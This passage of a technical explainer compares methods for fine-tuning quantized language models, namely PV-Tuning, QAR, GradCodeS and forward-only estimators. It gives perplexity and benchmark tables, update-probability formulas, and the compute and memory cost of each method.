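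In practice, PV-Tuning picks the weights with the largest updates proposed by the Adam optimizer, until the total change reaches about 1% of the weight vector's norm. It doesn't measure the loss before keeping the new codes, so the guarantee for the exact method doesn't apply.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for Llama-2-7B in three compressed formats. In the last two, each code stands for a group of weights instead of a single one.

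| Fine-tuning method | Single weights, 2.14 bits | Groups, 1.58 bits | Groups, 2.01 bits (AQLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous parameters only | 16.77 | 8.17 | 6.69 |
| Gradient step, then rounding | 16.73 | 8.19 | 6.68 |
| Stochastic rounding | 11.97 | 8.02 | 6.56 |
| Straight-through estimator | 8.79 | 7.76 | 6.41 |
| PV-Tuning | 8.49 | 7.38 | 6.13 |
| PV-Tuning with straight-through estimator | 8.43 | 7.32 | 5.90 |

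The first two rows are almost identical, so letting the codes change by rounding after each gradient step gained almost nothing. The straight-through estimator does much better, and PV-Tuning improves on it by 0.3 to 0.4. Adding latent weights to PV-Tuning helps slightly more, which suggests that accumulating small updates is useful even when the method can take large steps.

### QAR: random steps without latent weights

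QAR, the method of Xu and colleagues, also changes codes directly without testing the result. It computes the gradient at the quantized weights and then moves each code one step downhill with a certain probability. For a weight with update direction *u*, scale *s* and learning rate η, the probability is

$$p = \frac{\eta|u|}{s} \cdot \frac{|u|^\gamma}{\text{average of } |u|^\gamma \text{ in the group}}$$

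up to a maximum of 1. The first factor is the crossing probability derived earlier for latent weights. With γ = 0, QAR therefore imitates ordinary quantization-aware training without storing latent weights. A larger γ favours weights with strong gradients.

Suppose four weights in a group have updates of size 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the first factor gives probabilities of 2%, 2%, 2% and 6%. With γ = 1, these become 1.3% for the first three and 12% for the last. With γ = 8, the last weight has a 24% chance of changing, and the others almost never change.

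For exact gradients, Xu and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient falls towards a limit. If all weights have curvature *L* and scale *s*, each contributes (½*Ls*)² to this limit. The theorem therefore guarantees no further improvement once the gradient reaches about the size at which a whole step is no longer certain to help. The gradient here excludes weights that are already at the end of their range and can't move further downhill.

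Noisy gradients weaken the case for a large γ, because a weight can have a large gradient by chance. In tests on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the best γ was 16 at 2 bits, 2 at 4 bits and 0 at 8 bits. The final losses, averaged over three runs, were:

| Weight bits | Quantization-aware training | QAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.943 | 5.753 |
| 4 | 3.227 | 3.278 |
| 8 | 2.974 | 2.974 |

QAR was better at 2 bits, slightly worse at 4 and equal at 8. Both methods produced poor 2-bit models, so this advantage may not matter in practice. The comparison may also favour QAR because the latent weights were stored in BF16, whose coarse spacing had stopped late updates in the same project.

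The memory saving is more reliable. The largest was 26.3%, for Llama-3.2-3B at 2 bits, and the saving fell to 22.5% at 4 bits and 14.9% at 8 bits. It is limited because Adam still stores two running averages for every weight, which together take 4 bytes in this setup. QAR replaces only the 2-byte latent weight, with a value that takes a quarter of a byte at 2 bits. The running averages also preserve some information from earlier batches, and an editor making a single change wouldn't have that information.

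### How guided search performs

Wu and colleagues compared GradCodeS with other methods that produce a fully 4-bit model. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Source of the updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 25.9% |
| Quantized evolution strategies | forward passes only | 26.4% |
| QuZO | forward passes only | 26.5% |
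| QZO | forward passes only, changing scales | 27.6% |
| L4Q | straight-through gradient | 31.1% |
| PV-Tuning | gradient, few codes at a time | 36.9% |
| GradCodeS | gradient and measured loss | 41.6% |

The lead over PV-Tuning is much larger than the variation between runs, and GradCodeS also did better on the two other models tested. Its low-rank version reached 45.7% against 38.7% on Qwen3-0.6B, and 67.1% against 63.1% on Llama-3.2-3B. But Wu and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and no model had more than about 3 billion parameters. PV-Tuning was also used outside its main range of 1 to 2 bits per weight.

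The forward-only methods barely improved on the starting model, but quantized evolution strategies had done much better on the Countdown task. The poor results here may therefore be due more to the task and training budget than to a general weakness of the methods.

GradCodeS even beat a 16-bit model fine-tuned with an adapter, which reached 38.9%. But when the training set grew from 7,000 to 167,000 examples, the 16-bit model reached 55.9% and GradCodeS 54.5%. This pattern fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that restricting the weights to a few values reduces overfitting on small datasets.

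The earlier comparison between the code gradient and the weight gradient also included two ways of sampling candidates without a gradient:

| Candidates sampled from | How often selected | Average loss when selected |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.8% | 0.2955 |
| Random neighbouring codes | 38.2% | 0.2963 |
| Weight gradient | 48.6% | 0.2951 |
| Code gradient | 68.0% | 0.2949 |

The percentages add up to more than 100, so they probably show how often each sampler improved on the current codes. If so, even the best sampler found no improvement in about a third of attempts. The gradient clearly helps the search find acceptable changes, but the differences in loss are tiny.

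Removing the guidance reduced performance, and freezing either the scales or the codes reduced it more. None of these tests removes the loss measurement. Testing a version that accepts one guided candidate without measuring its loss would show how much of the improvement comes from that measurement. Until someone runs that comparison, the results support GradCodeS as a whole more than the principle behind it.

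### The cost of one update

The methods need very different amounts of computation and memory. In the table, *n* is the number of random directions in a forward-only estimate, and *M* is the number of candidates in a guided search. The last column excludes activations and temporary values.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through training | 1 | 1 | latent weights, gradient, two optimizer averages |
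| QAR | 1 | 1 | codes, scales, gradient of one layer at a time, two optimizer averages |
| Forward-only estimate | 2*n* | 0 | codes, scales, random seeds |
| GradCodeS | *M* + 2 | 1 or 2 | codes, scales, gradient, best candidate so far |

As published, GradCodeS recomputes the gradient after updating the scales, which requires a second backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one update with ten candidates takes as much compute as 14 to 16 forward passes, compared with 3 for straight-through training and 2 for a forward-only estimate with one random direction. Wu and colleagues found the extra compute worthwhile. In their timing test, the other methods improved quickly at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy.

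Forward-only methods use much less memory. Shang and colleagues calculate that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters takes 56 GB before activations: 14 GB for the weights, 14 GB for the gradient and 28 GB for Adam's running averages. A forward-only method on a 4-bit model needs about 3.5 GB for the codes, plus a little for the scales. Any method that stores the whole gradient in 16 bits adds 14 GB, four times the size of the codes.

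An editor who makes only a few changes can save memory by computing the gradient one layer at a time and discarding it after choosing the candidates. Testing the candidates can also take less computation. If they all change only layer 24 of a 32-layer model, the activations entering that layer are the same for every test, so the editor can compute them once and then run only the last nine layers for each candidate.
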